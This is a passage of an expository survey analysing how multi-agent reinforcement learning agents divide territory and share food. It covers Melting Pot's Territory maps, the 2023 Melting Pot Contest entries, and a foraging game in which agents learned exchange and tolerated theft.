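| Random actions | 10.4 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 1.8 |

The designers expected the universalization test, in which nine copies of one agent play together, to expose overly aggressive policies. A3C lost less than 3% of its score there, so its agents did not need a mix of bold and timid policies to stay peaceful. OPRE lost 13%, which suggests that a few of its agents did well partly because their neighbours behaved differently.

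Sharing rewards had no consistent effect in Rooms, lowering the scores of A3C and OPRE but more than quadrupling V-MPO's. On the open orchard map, prosocial agents did several times better than selfish ones with all three algorithms, because the selfish agents depleted the apples. A selfish player in Rooms can do well without concern for others because its resource is available immediately and does not run out. Sharing rewards probably made the value of painting harder to learn, as it did with guarding in the walled orchard.

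Prosocial V-MPO earned 233.3, so the algorithm could learn to use the rooms well. Its selfish agents earned only 54.4, perhaps because they fought, whereas prosocial agents share all rewards and so gain nothing from taking a neighbour's walls. But Leibo and colleagues trained each population only once per map, so chance may also explain part of the gap. An average of 54.4 could come from nine players with about six walls each or from a few survivors in a wrecked map.

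### One aggressor among eight residents

The designers created the aggressive strangers by training them alongside agents rewarded for destructive shooting. The strangers themselves received only the ordinary reward for painted walls, but they became fairly aggressive too.

One such stranger reduced the scores of the eight A3C residents by an average of 49.9 points each, or 399 in total, which is the peacetime income of 1.7 players. OPRE residents lost the income of 2.3 players, and prosocial V-MPO residents that of 2.5. The losses would have been much larger if conflict had usually spread from room to room across the whole map. They are about what one would expect if the aggressor ruined two neighbours early on and the damage stopped there. But the averages would also fit conflict that reached every room in a fifth or a quarter of episodes and never started in the others, so they don't rule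 out the cascade that the designers feared.

Exploiters, which had trained with this aggressor, averaged 203.8. That recovers about a third of what the A3C residents had lost, so part of the damage came from the residents' lack of training with the aggressor. The rest may be hard to avoid when a neighbour destroys walls.

V-MPO's agents averaged 128.0 with the aggressor, up from 54.4 without it. Having one fewer player to share with cannot explain the increase, because even if the eight had divided the ninth player's whole income among themselves, they would have averaged only 61.2. The low score with nine copies of one agent also makes it unlikely that the particular mix of agents in self-play caused the low average there.

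The aggressor may have shot some V-MPO agents before they could do much damage, leaving the survivors with more intact walls and fewer rivals. Something similar seems to have happened in the Partnership orchard, where selfish visitors did best among strangers who kept shooting one another. Alternatively, the stranger's behaviour may have triggered a response that V-MPO agents did not make to one another, such as staying at home to defend. Counts of deaths and destroyed walls in both settings would help to decide between these explanations, because only the first requires some early deaths among the V-MPO residents.

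### Alone among aggressors

A lone A3C visitor among eight aggressors averaged 27.3 points. A player collecting points from 27 walls earns that much in about 100 steps, so the visitor may typically have lost its room soon after the paint dried, or it may have kept its room in one episode out of nine and lost it almost immediately in the rest. OPRE and V-MPO visitors earned about 6 points, less than a single wall yields over a full episode.

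The exploiter earned 273.4 in the same position, more than any of the populations averaged in peace. The designers suggest that eight aggressors are likely to fight among themselves, so a visitor can stay on its guard, wait for a battle to end and then take over the rooms of the dead. The visitors from peaceful populations had the same beam and chances but had not learned to do this.

These results also suggest that distance is a likelier explanation than skilled defence for why residents kept most of their income against a single aggressor. An aggressor has to break through one room to reach the next, so players further away can keep collecting rewards while it is busy with its neighbours. The rooms protected the group as a whole better than they protected players next to an attacker.

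### Staying at home without respecting anyone

A population with an average score of 236.3 cannot have fought much, since every death and destroyed wall lowers the score. But the score doesn't measure border violations or show why there were so few.

The map makes it especially hard to tell why a player stays out of the next room. Each player is the first to arrive in its own room and has the shortest walk to the inner walls, while anyone else has to break in. A player that stays out could be deferring to the occupant, avoiding its beam or avoiding the effort of the trip. Changing who arrives first would help separate these explanations, but the game assigns the rooms before anyone moves.

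The agents may also never have learned that invading increases their reward. With 27 walls producing reward, a player collects 0.27 points per step on average, in single points that arrive at random. To find out that taking the next room would add to this, it must shoot through a wall that may be one of its own, go in, paint, and wait 100 steps for the paint to dry. Each new wall raises its average reward by 0.01 points per step, or about 4%. A learning agent could easily miss such a small, delayed improvement, especially if the neighbour shot it during its early attempts. Painting the walls around it is much easier to learn, because its reward starts at zero and each wall makes a large difference.

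*Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* includes an account of this problem by one entrant, MeltingTeam. The group's biggest challenge on the map was getting agents to break walls and enter other rooms while also learning to defend themselves. It used PopArt, a method that rescales an agent's reward estimates as its rewards grow. At the learning rate from DeepMind's 2022 paper, the rescaling happened too fast, and the agents got stuck in a routine of never leaving their own rooms, which to an observer would look like respect for each other's territory.

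MeltingTeam then trained one agent among eight idle players and gave it a bonus for claiming walls, larger for a first claim than for a repeat. The agent learned to break walls and claim resources across the map, ignoring the other players. In the next stage, two copies of it learned together among seven idle players. They received rewards for first claims and for hitting others, and penalties for reclaiming walls, using beams and getting hit. A final stage with three or four learners brought only marginal improvements.

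This is direct evidence that learning agents on this map can keep to their rooms because they don't know how to invade. It doesn't prove that the A3C agents of 2021 stayed in their rooms for the same reason, since MeltingTeam used related algorithms with different settings, and the paint in its version dried four times as fast. But anyone who attributes the 2021 agents' behavior to respect for prior claims would first have to show that those agents knew how to invade.

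### Neighbours that do nothing

In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues added two tests relevant to this question. In one, eight residents share the map with a player that does nothing. In the other, a single visitor joins eight players that do nothing.

Players can gain from an idle neighbour because anyone can shoot it without risk and its walls stay grey. With the faster-drying paint of 2022, a player that painted one wall every three steps would earn about 250 points from its own room in a 1,000-step episode. Adding the idle player's room would bring in about 230 more, minus whatever it lost by breaking in. In the test with eight idle players, it could in principle earn nearly 1,500 by painting all nine rooms, though walking and breaking walls would reduce this total.

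The designers worry that a single idle player could upset a stable division. Whoever takes over the idle player's room has twice as much territory to defend, which could tempt their other neighbours to invade and set off the same chain of conflict as before. To avoid this, the eight residents would need to agree on how to divide the new land, or the winner would need to be able to hold it.

A population could also pass this test without noticing the idle player, since everyone earns the usual income if nobody enters its room. Agapiou and colleagues designed the test with eight idle players to catch this. With nobody to fear and no border agreement to preserve, a capable agent should earn a very high reward. They write that an agent that does well with one idle player but poorly with eight probably just failed to respond to the opportunity.

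They ran these tests on copies of each population saved at intervals during training, and plotted learning curves averaged over three runs. With eight idle players, an agent acting at random did better than some of the trained agents, but worse than most. Respect for neighbours can hardly explain such low scores, because an agent that faced no threat and promptly painted only its own room would probably beat one that moved, painted and fired at random. Some of the trained agents therefore seem to have failed even at the part of the game that needs no restraint, perhaps because they had seen nothing like a map of idle players in training.

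Idle neighbours show whether an agent can take advantage of free land, but they are a poor test of whether it respects a claim, because an idle player never paints the room it occupies. An agent that takes the grey walls might have left them alone if the neighbour had painted them blue, and an agent that stays out may not know how to get in.

The test would be much more informative with a small change: let the neighbour paint its room, switch the neighbour off, and compare the result with a neighbour that never painted. The walls would be worth the same to an invader in both cases, and nobody would fight back. If agents regularly broke into grey rooms but left painted ones alone, they would be giving up reward because of an earlier claim. They might still be avoiding a danger they had learned to associate with painted rooms, so it would help to place the neighbour equally close to the entrance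 in both cases. The agents would also have to stop learning before the comparison, as in any test with a helpless owner.

### The Melting Pot Contest

Territory: Rooms was one of four games in a contest at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, along with Clean Up, the berry-planting game Allelopathic Harvest and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that the contest drew over 600 participants in more than 100 teams and that several entries beat the existing baselines. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page, the organisers wanted to advance cooperative AI and build agreement on how to measure cooperation.

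The contest's host, AIcrowd, used Melting Pot's standard score, which leaves out the strangers' rewards. During development, teams could practise on four versions of Rooms: one aggressor among residents, one visitor among aggressors, and the two tests with idle players. For the final ranking, the organisers used 51 new scenarios across the four games. In an idle population, an agent that stays at home misses most of the available reward, so teams had a strong reason to train their agents to invade.

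The winner used hand-written rules for each game rather than learning agents, which matches the entry that the contest appendix attributes to a team called Marlshmallows. In Rooms, its agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and paint shots, and treat any neighbour that does not perform the same sequence as a stranger. From step 70, they break through walls to reach areas that are unclaimed or claimed by strangers. They look for the shortest safe path, attack strangers that have just fired and cannot yet fire again, and retreat when injured.

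Agents that meet for the first time later in the game have to identify themselves by firing paint. Strangers also fire paint, so the programmer added a check. There are only eight other players to greet, so a player that fires paint more than eight times must be a stranger.

The program targets only walls that are unclaimed or held by strangers, so it leaves its teammates' walls alone even when they are easy to reach. This is a kind of respect for property, but it extends only to the group. It also makes sense for agents scored on their average reward, because taking a wall from a teammate gains the team nothing. As with Gallego's identical programs in the apple-gathering game, we can infer little from this about what separate selfish learners would do.

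Team rookie combined neural networks with hand-written strategies. It thought players in this game should be "extremely aggressive" because dead players never return. Its agents also started with a recognition signal, painting only the middle of the wall on each of their four sides, and then encroached on the other players.

Two teams built a preference for first claims into their rewards. MeltingTeam did so with its bonuses. Tess-v1 gave its agents 0.75 for capturing a wall and 1 for killing another player, and took away 0.05 for each wall they destroyed. In the part of training meant for team play, agents earned nothing for capturing a wall that another agent had already claimed. This gave them little reason to repaint a neighbour's wall and a strong reason to kill the neighbour. If an agent trained this way left painted walls alone, it would be because of the designers' reward, much as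 the penalty for crossing an invisible line kept the "good partners" on their own side of the orchard rooms.

Team monkey_king's rules come closest to the Bourgeois strategy of fighting as owner and yielding as intruder. For the first 35 steps, an agent paints its own room and avoids painting through to the other side of the walls. It then stands in the centre and keeps watch. If another agent repaints one of its walls, it paints over the change and claims the offender's side of the wall too. If another agent starts to break in, it waits by the hole and shoots the intruder on entry. After step 100, it also claims adjacent walls that nobody holds. After step 200, it may invade the room above, but only if most of the walls there are still unclaimed.

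In effect, monkey_king's agent treats paint as a sign of ownership. It does not invade a neighbour that has painted its room, but it targets one that has done nothing, even though that neighbour was in its room first. The agent does not yield completely, because a neighbour can lose more to its retaliation than the neighbour took. A programmer chose every rule, so the entry is not evidence that such behaviour emerges through learning. It does show that an agent with Melting Pot's narrow field of view can follow a fairly simple ownership rule and still finish among the leading teams.

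### A later look at the winners

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, re-examined the contest results to see whether the top entries had won by cooperating well. They estimated an average score of about 1.2 across 26 final entries, where 1 is the best result of the earlier baseline agents. They then used the organisers' labels for the social skills each scenario required, such as following conventions or reciprocating, and kept seven of these skills for their model.

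The model gives each entry an ability θ<sub>j</sub> for each demand j, and a base rate ρ for demands that are absent. It predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven factors, θ<sub>j</sub> for each demand that is present and ρ for each that is absent. In a scenario that requires only convention following, an entry with a base rate of 0.95 and a convention-following ability of 0.7 would score 0.95<sup>6</sup> × 0.7, or 0.51. An entry with 0.9 for both would score 0.48, although it is much better at following conventions.

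Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones were better at following conventions and reciprocating. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that leading teams gained much of their edge in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. The structure of the model may exaggerate this pattern, because ρ enters the product several times when a scenario lacks most of the demands. An entry that does well everywhere will therefore tend to get a high ρ, whatever the reason for its success.

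The analysis also pools all four games without adjusting for differences between maps, so it cannot show how well any entry cooperated in Rooms. The written strategies are more direct evidence. Several leading teams worked hard to get agents out of their own rooms and into other players', and the scoring rule gave them no reason to do otherwise because it ignored the strangers' losses. The organisers also compared the strangers' rewards with those of the submitted agents on each map, and took the comparison as support for using more than one measure of cooperation.

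## Territory: Open and Territory: Inside Out: borders without rooms

In Territory: Rooms, each player starts inside a ready-made territory, but on Melting Pot's other two Territory maps, players must divide the walls among themselves. Territory: Open starts nine players close together in an open space, some distance from the walls. Territory: Inside Out starts five players around the outside of a maze that changes every episode. In 2021, selfish agents in Open received 13 to 16 times as much reward as players acting at random, but adding a single unfamiliar player that kept claiming whatever it could reach reduced their reward by about a third. Researchers have not yet found clear evidence on either map that learning agents leave a wall alone because another player claimed it first.

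### A crowded start

Open has more walls in some areas than others, so several players are likely to head for the same rich area, and those who arrive late have to repaint, fight or go somewhere poorer. The layout doesn't decide who gets there first, so an agent can arrive first in one episode and late in the next. Open is therefore much closer to the Hawk-Dove model, where each player has an even chance of being the owner, than a map that gives everyone a room would be.

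Players could also shoot their rivals before anyone has painted anything. If all nine would otherwise end up with equal shares, removing one rival raises the shooter's share by only an eighth, because the other seven survivors gain just as much. A shooter that loses the fight loses its whole share. If p is its chance of winning, the attack is worthwhile only when p/8 is greater than 1 − p, so p must be above 8/9, or 89%. For n players the threshold is (n − 1)/n, which is 80% with the five players of Inside Out and 50% when only two are left. Attacking therefore becomes more attractive with each death.

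### Scores on the open map

The strangers that Leibo and colleagues used in Open differed from the aggressors in Rooms. They ran around claiming as much as they could, often painted over one another's walls and rarely fired their beams. The table gives the average reward of the players being tested.

| Players | With training partners | Nine copies of one agent | Eight residents, one stranger | One visitor, eight strangers |
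|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 77.3 | 63.0 | 53.1 | 60.4 |
| OPRE | 60.6 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 58.2 |
| V-MPO | 62.6 | 57.7 | 40.5 | 94.2 |
| Prosocial A3C | 19.7 | 14.9 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 58.5 | 47.0 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 23.0 | 25.6 | 17.1 | 39.0 |
| Exploiter | – | – | 45.1 | 60.5 |
| Random actions | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 7.5 |

The maps have different numbers of walls, and players in Open lose time walking to them, so A3C's scores of 236.3 in Rooms and 77.3 in Open don't measure how much its agents fought on each map. Comparing scores within one map is safer because the walls stay the same and only the co-players change. Even then, an average doesn't show how the players divided the walls. A score of 77.3 could come from nine players with about nine walls each, or from three with 26 each and six with none.

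Nine copies of one A3C agent earned 18% less than the usual mix of nine different agents, whereas in Rooms the loss was under 3%. One possible reason is that the agents had learned to go to different parts of the map. If one agent always goes north and another south, they avoid each other, but nine copies of the northern agent crowd into the same area. In Rooms, the copies start apart, so they don't crowd each other. A division based on individual habits would look peaceful to an observer even though it didn't depend on who arrived first.

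### A stranger that paints over other players' walls

One stranger reduced the average reward of the eight residents by 31% for A3C, 27% for OPRE and 35% for V-MPO. The A3C residents lost 194 points between them. Some of these points presumably went to the stranger, and others went to nobody, because under the 2021 rules a repainted wall gave no reward for 100 steps. The group therefore lost about one point each time a wall was repainted, and another when it was painted back.

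Leibo and colleagues suggest that the right response is often to shoot the stranger early, so that the others can divide the walls by whatever convention they learned in training. The A3C residents could have averaged about 87 points if they had shot the stranger at the start and shared its portion. They averaged 53.1, so they probably seldom shot it in time. Exploiters, which had trained with this stranger, did even worse, at 45.1.

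A lone visitor among eight such strangers did surprisingly well. OPRE earned nearly as much as at home, and V-MPO earned about 50% more. A3C kept 78% of its home score here, but only 12% as a visitor among aggressors in Rooms. The difference in the strangers' behavior probably explains much of this gap, because a player that loses a wall to a painter can claim another, while one that loses a gunfight is out for the rest of the episode.

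V-MPO's 94.2 is also well above the exploiter's 60.5, which was meant to be a rough upper limit. The designers describe two ways for a visitor to play among these strangers. It can run around with them, claiming and reclaiming, or it can hold an area and shoot anyone who comes too close, which they expect to earn more if it works. V-MPO's score fits the second approach, which would be a case of exclusion, but only a count of its shots could confirm this. The visitor had little opportunity to respect prior claims, since the strangers ignored them.

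### Why sharing rewards didn't help

Prosocial agents did worse than their selfish counterparts in all twelve comparisons in the table. Among training partners, prosocial OPRE came close to selfish OPRE, but prosocial A3C earned only a quarter as much as selfish A3C.

These agents more likely failed to learn to paint than fought over walls, because a player that shares all rewards gains nothing by taking a neighbour's wall. A dry wall yields 0.01 points per step on average, so when nine players share the reward, the painter receives about 0.001, and only after it has walked to the wall and waited 100 steps for the paint to dry. It also receives a share of the other eight players' rewards, whatever it does. Leibo and colleagues mention this "lazy agent" problem as a general difficulty with shared rewards. In Rooms, the walls are right next to each player from the start, which may be why prosocial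 V-MPO scored 233.3 there and only 23.0 in Open.

OPRE's results point to a different weakness. Its prosocial agents had clearly learned to paint, since they earned 58.5 among themselves, but they earned only 21.1 with one stranger present. That is a 64% drop, compared with 27% for selfish OPRE agents facing the same stranger. The prosocial agents had trained with partners that had no reason to take walls from them, so the agents had little need to learn to guard walls or paint them back. Selfish agents had trained with rivals that could gain by repainting walls. Leibo and colleagues give a similar explanation for prosocial agents' poor test scores in two other Melting Pot games.

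If this is right, the selfish agents in Open kept their walls partly by actively defending them. If neighbours had respected each other's claims during training, the selfish agents would not have needed to defend their walls, and they would have been as helpless against the stranger as the prosocial ones. The evidence is limited because Leibo and colleagues trained each population only once on this map.

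### A new maze every episode

Agents in a 2022 Melting Pot population trained for a billion steps, or about a million episodes of 1,000 steps. On a fixed map, they can learn where a border lies and never have to settle it again. Inside Out prevents this by generating its maze randomly. Its five players start outside the maze, paint their way in towards the centre and quickly run into one another. Agapiou and colleagues write that agents need to "rapidly negotiate tacit agreements" about their borders to score well. The players can't talk, so they can only reach agreement through where they go, what they paint and when they shoot.

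To form a border, players need only paint grey walls and stop at another player's colour. Two players who follow this rule will form a border wherever they meet, in any maze, and each will keep what it painted first. But the same border could appear if each player sticks to the part of the maze in front of its starting place, or turns back when it sees an armed rival.

An experimenter could distinguish these cases by holding one player back for 50 steps, long enough for a neighbour to paint about 17 extra walls. If both players respect first claims, the late starter will leave those walls alone and end up with fewer walls. If each keeps to its own sector, the neighbour won't paint the extra walls, and the border will stay in its usual place. If the border depends on force, the late starter will push it back whenever it is as well placed to shoot as its neighbour.

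### Aggressive, inactive and tolerant neighbours

Agapiou and colleagues built six tests for Inside Out by combining three kinds of stranger with two group sizes. The table summarises the behaviour they expect to work well.

| Strangers | Four tested players, one stranger | One tested player, four strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Defend the walls, or flee to unoccupied areas | Defend against attack from any direction, or flee |
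| Inactive | Divide the extra territory without upsetting the peace | Claim as much as possible |
| Tolerant | Tolerate the neighbour | Claim a large territory |

The tests with aggressors show whether an agent can defend itself and whether it knows when to leave. Suppose a player has ten dry walls, and ten grey ones are 20 steps away. At the usual discount factor of 0.99, walking there and painting one wall every three steps is worth about 5.6. Staying to fight is worth 10 times the chance of winning, so the player should leave unless that chance is above 56%. If winning would also free ten of the aggressor's walls for repainting, the threshold falls to about a third.

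This calculation leaves out another drawback of flight. If owners usually run away, their opponents learn that attacking is rewarded. A population could then end up with the reverse of the Bourgeois rule, in which intruders fight and owners yield. An agent that saves itself by fleeing in one of these tests may therefore come from a population in which no claim is secure.

When one player in Inside Out is inactive, each of the other four can have a quarter of the maze instead of a fifth. Agapiou and colleagues worry that this could break a tacit peace if some players take more than others or if borders move from their usual positions. They also added inactive players to Open, where each share grows only from a ninth to an eighth, and they expect hardly any effect there. Shares in Rooms grow by the same small amount, but the extra territory is harder to divide because it comes as a whole room.

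When all the strangers are inactive, an agent has no rival for any wall. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the agent can easily shoot these players. Shooting them would gain it nothing, since they never paint, but early in the episode it can't know that they will stay inactive.

The tolerant strangers come closest to testing respect for a claim. They paint a moderate territory, mostly tolerate their neighbours and sometimes defend themselves if attacked. The designers recommend tolerance when four residents share the maze with one of these strangers, but they expect a lone visitor among four such strangers to do well by claiming a large territory.

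The way Melting Pot counts rewards helps explain this difference. With the 2022 paint, when one tested player repaints another's dry wall, their combined reward falls by 0.22. If the wall belongs to a stranger, the stranger's loss doesn't count, and the tested players' total rises by 0.78. Among four residents and one stranger, a resident that takes a wall from a random neighbour raises the group's total by only 0.03 on average, so even slight retaliation makes tolerance the better policy. The lone visitor's neighbours are all strangers, so each unpunished theft adds 0.78 to its reward.

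Comparing a visitor's behaviour among inactive strangers and among tolerant ones would be more informative than either score alone. If an agent paints the whole maze when its neighbours are inactive but stops at painted walls when they are tolerant, it can expand but doesn't for some reason connected with the paint or the painters. It may still be avoiding retaliation, as tolerant strangers sometimes fight back. The experimenter would also have to count repainted walls, because a visitor among tolerant neighbours finds fewer grey walls and would earn less reward even if it ignored their territory.

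In the test with four tolerant strangers, most trained agents did better than a random player, but some did worse. Those agents may have avoided other players altogether, or started fights and lost. Respect for claims is a poor explanation, since these strangers claim only moderate territories and a respectful visitor could still paint the grey walls.

### An upper limit that failed

In the Inside Out test with four aggressors, even exploiters trained for a billion steps in that situation did no better than a random player. Exploiters beat the random player among eight aggressors in both Open and Rooms, although the designers had trained those aggressors by the same method. In Inside Out, the exploiter has neither a room to paint in safely nor a fixed layout to learn, and four aggressors may also waste less time fighting one another than eight do.

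This failure inflates the other agents' rescaled scores, which run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. Suppose the random player and the exploiter both earn 5 points, and three trained populations earn 6, 8 and 10. Their rescaled scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so the last population looks as if it has solved the problem. If the exploiter had earned 55, the same three would have scored 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1. Agapiou and colleagues' overview averages the rescaled scores over all of a map's tests, so the inflated scores also raise the averages for Inside Out.

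### Variation between algorithms and between co-players

Vargas, Kastel and colleagues used Inside Out to test MAPS, a learning method they describe in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Each agent has a second network that monitors the first and places a high or low bet on its performance. During training, a high bet is correct when the latest reward is above a running average. The researchers left out another part of MAPS, in which the networks build up their responses gradually, because it required too much computation.

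Five agents trained together for 1.5 million steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds. The average reward was 63.5 without the second network and 76.5 with it. If the second network had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments. The higher reward may have come from painting faster or from losing fewer walls and players in fights. The agents earned these rewards among training partners, so the results don't show how they would treat a stranger.

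For comparison, Vargas and colleagues report an average of 80.3 for ACB, the 2022 version of A3C, from DeepMind's much longer training. The spread is 48.0, or 60% of that average, so ACB's lead of 3.8 points means little.

The researchers chose Inside Out because scores there varied so much. They took DeepMind's 2022 results for 37 Melting Pot games that are not zero-sum and calculated each game's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Inside Out had the highest positive value. This statistic compares different learning algorithms on the same map, so it doesn't measure how much one agent's score depends on its co-players. Scores could vary widely between algorithms but little between co-players.

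The 2021 tests provide more direct evidence about co-players. In Open, A3C's average ranged from 53.1 to 77.3 across the four kinds of co-players, and V-MPO's from 40.5 to 94.2. In Rooms, A3C's ranged from 27.3 to 236.3. The lowest of these comes from a lone visitor among eight aggressors, so the wider range in Rooms reflects more aggressive co-players as well as a different map.

### Stable self-play and unfamiliar opponents

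Newer test suites mostly omit the Territory maps. None of the nine games in *SocialJax* is a Territory map, and *OpenSocialJax* extends only Clean Up and Commons Harvest. It does generate new layouts and hidden rules, as Inside Out generates new mazes. Eight language models tested on them worked out many of the rules and often improved after their first trial, but this did not reliably lead to lasting cooperation.

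*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Rooms map for a two-player race in which the first player to claim a wall gets 1 point and the other loses 1. Later claims earn nothing, so neither player has a reason to take a wall from the other.

Two agents that train against each other can stay evenly matched while getting worse against other opponents. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents on a simpler game, played on an open grid of 10 by 10 tiles. An agent paints each tile it steps on and can lock the tile under it so that its opponent can't reclaim it. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins. After 8,000 episodes of training, an agent won 73.5% of its games against a player acting at random. By episode 12,000 it won only 21.6%, although a second random player would have won about half. Throughout the decline,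 the two trained agents won about equally often against each other. Singh concludes that each had specialised in countering its partner and had lost the ability to play anyone else.

Because the game is zero-sum, the two agents could never benefit from a truce, so the result isn't evidence about peaceful borders in particular. It does show that researchers can't judge how robust a division of territory is by watching the agents that learned it together.

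Singh largely fixed the problem by replacing the partner with a random player in 20% of training episodes. The win rate against random play, averaged over ten runs, rose to 77.1%, with individual runs between 55.7% and 93.9%. Researchers could train agents for Inside Out in the same way, since Melting Pot places few limits on training. But a random player doesn't defend its walls or respect anyone else's, so practice against it would mainly teach agents to cope with an erratic neighbour.

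## Tolerated theft and exchange in a foraging world

A player in the Territory games earns as much from its tenth wall as from its first, so it always gains by keeping one. But an animal that has eaten well gets little from another mouthful and may let a hungry rival have it, which anthropologists call tolerated theft. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report something similar among learning agents that gather food and carry it to a campfire. Most groups learned to swap food in pairs. In a few groups, one agent gave some food to a third agent that would otherwise have interfered with its trading. Neither outcome depends on a rule about who owns the food.

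### When another portion is not worth defending

Suppose a hunter has five portions of meat. The first portion anyone eats is worth 16, and the next ones are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1. A newcomer arrives with nothing, and the hunter loses 3 in value for each portion it drives the newcomer away from.

| Portion at stake | Worth to the hunter | Worth to the newcomer | What the hunter does |
|---|---|---|---|
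| The hunter's fifth | 1 | 16 | Lets it go |
| The hunter's fourth | 2 | 8 | Lets it go |
| The hunter's third | 4 | 4 | Defends it |

The hunter loses 3 by giving up two portions, while defending them would have cost 6. The newcomer gains 24.

A newcomer may stay away for the same reason. If it has already eaten two portions elsewhere, the two that the hunter would give up are worth only 4 and 2 to it, a total of 6, so it will not make a trip that would use up 7. The hunter then keeps all five portions without a fight, and the newcomer appears to respect the hunter's property.

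In *Food-Sharing Models*, Jaeggi and Gurven (2018) trace the idea to the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones, who argued in 1987 that sharing should be common when food comes in large, rare packages. They illustrate it with a collared peccary, a pig-like animal hunted by the Ache of Paraguay. With their assumed rate of diminishing returns, a hunter who gives away one kilogram of a whole peccary loses the equivalent of 102 kilocalories, while a person with no meat gains 6,172. Even a hunter with six kilograms left loses only 1,378 by giving away another.

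In Hawk-Dove terms, the owner plays Dove and the latecomer plays Hawk, the reverse of the Bourgeois rule. Nothing in Maynard Smith's simplest model favours this reversal, but here the latecomer's hunger does. Jaeggi and Gurven stress that the two need not fight first, since an owner with plenty does best to give way.

*A marginal model of tolerated theft* (1996) compares what the next portion of food is worth to each side. It predicts that tolerated theft is most likely with packages of intermediate size and in small groups, and that the two sides will divide the food unequally more often than equally.

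Real sharing usually has causes besides tolerated theft. Jaeggi and Gurven cite a meta-analysis of 25 studies of human foragers and other primates, which found that tolerated theft, kinship and reciprocity each had a separate effect of similar size.

### Four agents and a campfire

Garbus and Pollack's Trading Game is a small grid with two patches of fruit in the left corners, two patches of greens in the right corners and a campfire in the middle. Each patch grows five units of food every morning. An agent can step in four directions, stand still, pick up all the fruit or all the greens on its square, or put down half a unit of either. It cannot hit another agent or take food that another agent is carrying, but any agent can pick up food that is on the ground.

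At each step, an agent automatically eats 0.1 units of each food it carries. It earns 1 point if it eats both foods and 0.1 points if it eats only one. It also earns 1 point for each unit of newly grown food it collects, but none for picking up food that an agent has put down.

Days and nights last 24 steps each. An agent away from the fire at night loses points, up to 10 per step when it is darkest, but the nine squares around the fire are safe. A day is long enough to empty only one patch, so an agent has to stay out for part of the night to gather both foods.

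Garbus and Pollack trained four agents together with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each agent had its own network and reward, a memory and a discount factor of 0.99. It could see a seven-by-seven area of squares, tell the other three agents apart and see what each was carrying. Nothing about food on the ground showed which agent had left it there.

These rules make the same food worth much more to some agents than to others. Half a unit of greens lasts five steps. An agent with only greens gets 0.5 points from it, or nothing if it already has more than it can eat before the next harvest. An agent with only fruit gets an extra 4.5 points, because for five steps it earns 1 point per step instead of 0.1.

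### Learning to swap

For about 55,000 rounds of training, the agents gathered food by day and sat by the fire at night without trading. They occasionally dropped food at random, which eventually led to exchange. At first they exchanged only half a unit over three nights. Thousands of rounds later, the four agents were exchanging about nine units of fruit and nine of greens over three nights.

By then they had formed two pairs. The partners stood on neighbouring squares, and each put down half a unit of food. They then changed places, picked up what the other had left and went back to start again. Each pair swapped about 1.5 units of each food per night. This was close to the practical maximum because the agents ate some of their harvest on the way to the fire.

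Swapping would take fewer moves if both partners stood on the same square, but then either could grab the other's food immediately. Standing on separate squares gives each agent time to take its food back. To test whether this spacing protected the agents, Garbus and Pollack took control of one partner at a time and tried to cheat the other. They put food down and snatched it back once the partner had responded, or tried to take the partner's food without offering any. Every partner in these four groups got its food back.

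In *Holds enable one-shot reciprocal exchange*, Frean and Marsland (2022) argue that a fully safe exchange requires a shared hold on an object or on the other party, but that people usually make do with an "implicit" hold, the belief that they could grab hold if the other side started to cheat. An agent that stands on its own food until its partner has made an offer is in much the same position. It keeps its food because it is close enough to reclaim it, even if its partner recognises no claim.

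The agents were less careful with outsiders. The researchers steered an agent towards the other pair and stole from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the thief, some would not start trading while it stood next to them, and others stopped trading after the first theft.

### Which conditions led to exchange

The researchers also varied the food supply and the penalty for being out at night.

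| Largest penalty per step at night | Food in each patch | Groups trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 fruit, 5 greens | 5 | Swapping in pairs in four groups, tolerated theft in one |
| 10 | 6 of one food, 4 of the other | 10 | Tolerated theft in three groups; nearly equal swaps in the six others analysed |
| 3 | 5 fruit, 5 greens | 5 | The least exchange |
| 0 | 5 fruit, 5 greens | 5 | Slightly more exchange than at 3, but few gifts returned |

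A penalty of 3 was too small to keep agents by the fire. They stayed out to gather both foods for themselves, and ended up with less reward and a larger total penalty than agents facing a penalty of 10. With no penalty, agents sometimes dropped food they would never eat, and others picked it up. Agents carrying different foods often met but did not swap, even after ten days of training.

The unequal patches show how surplus leads to giving. Six units of food last an agent 60 steps, but a new harvest comes every 48, so an agent with the more plentiful food always has some left over. Early in training, such agents often gave food away. Once agents with the scarcer food began offering some in return, the exchange rate settled near one to one, although the supply was three to two. Garbus and Pollack don't explain this rate. Possibly, it arose because each swap moves half a unit in each direction,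 so an agent has to learn a different routine before it can trade three portions for two.

### Giving food to a troublemaker

In one of Garbus and Pollack's first five groups, the agents, named by colour, spread unevenly over the patches. Purple gathered both foods and had little need to trade. Blue and Orange shared a fruit patch, and Pink had a patch of greens to itself. At night, Pink put down some greens and walked towards Blue. Orange moved away from Blue to collect the greens, and Pink and Blue traded undisturbed. This happened in every test of the fully trained group.

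To test whether the gift mattered, the researchers took control of Pink and withheld the greens. Orange then stood where Pink and Blue needed to trade, and when Blue put down fruit, Orange stepped onto the square to take the fruit before Pink arrived.

The gift makes sense for Pink on the figures above. Pink loses at most 0.5 points by giving away half a unit of greens and gains about 4.5 from a swap with Blue. Pink therefore benefits if the gift raises the chance of completing one swap by more than about 11 percentage points. Orange gets the 4.5 points that greens are worth to an agent with only fruit.

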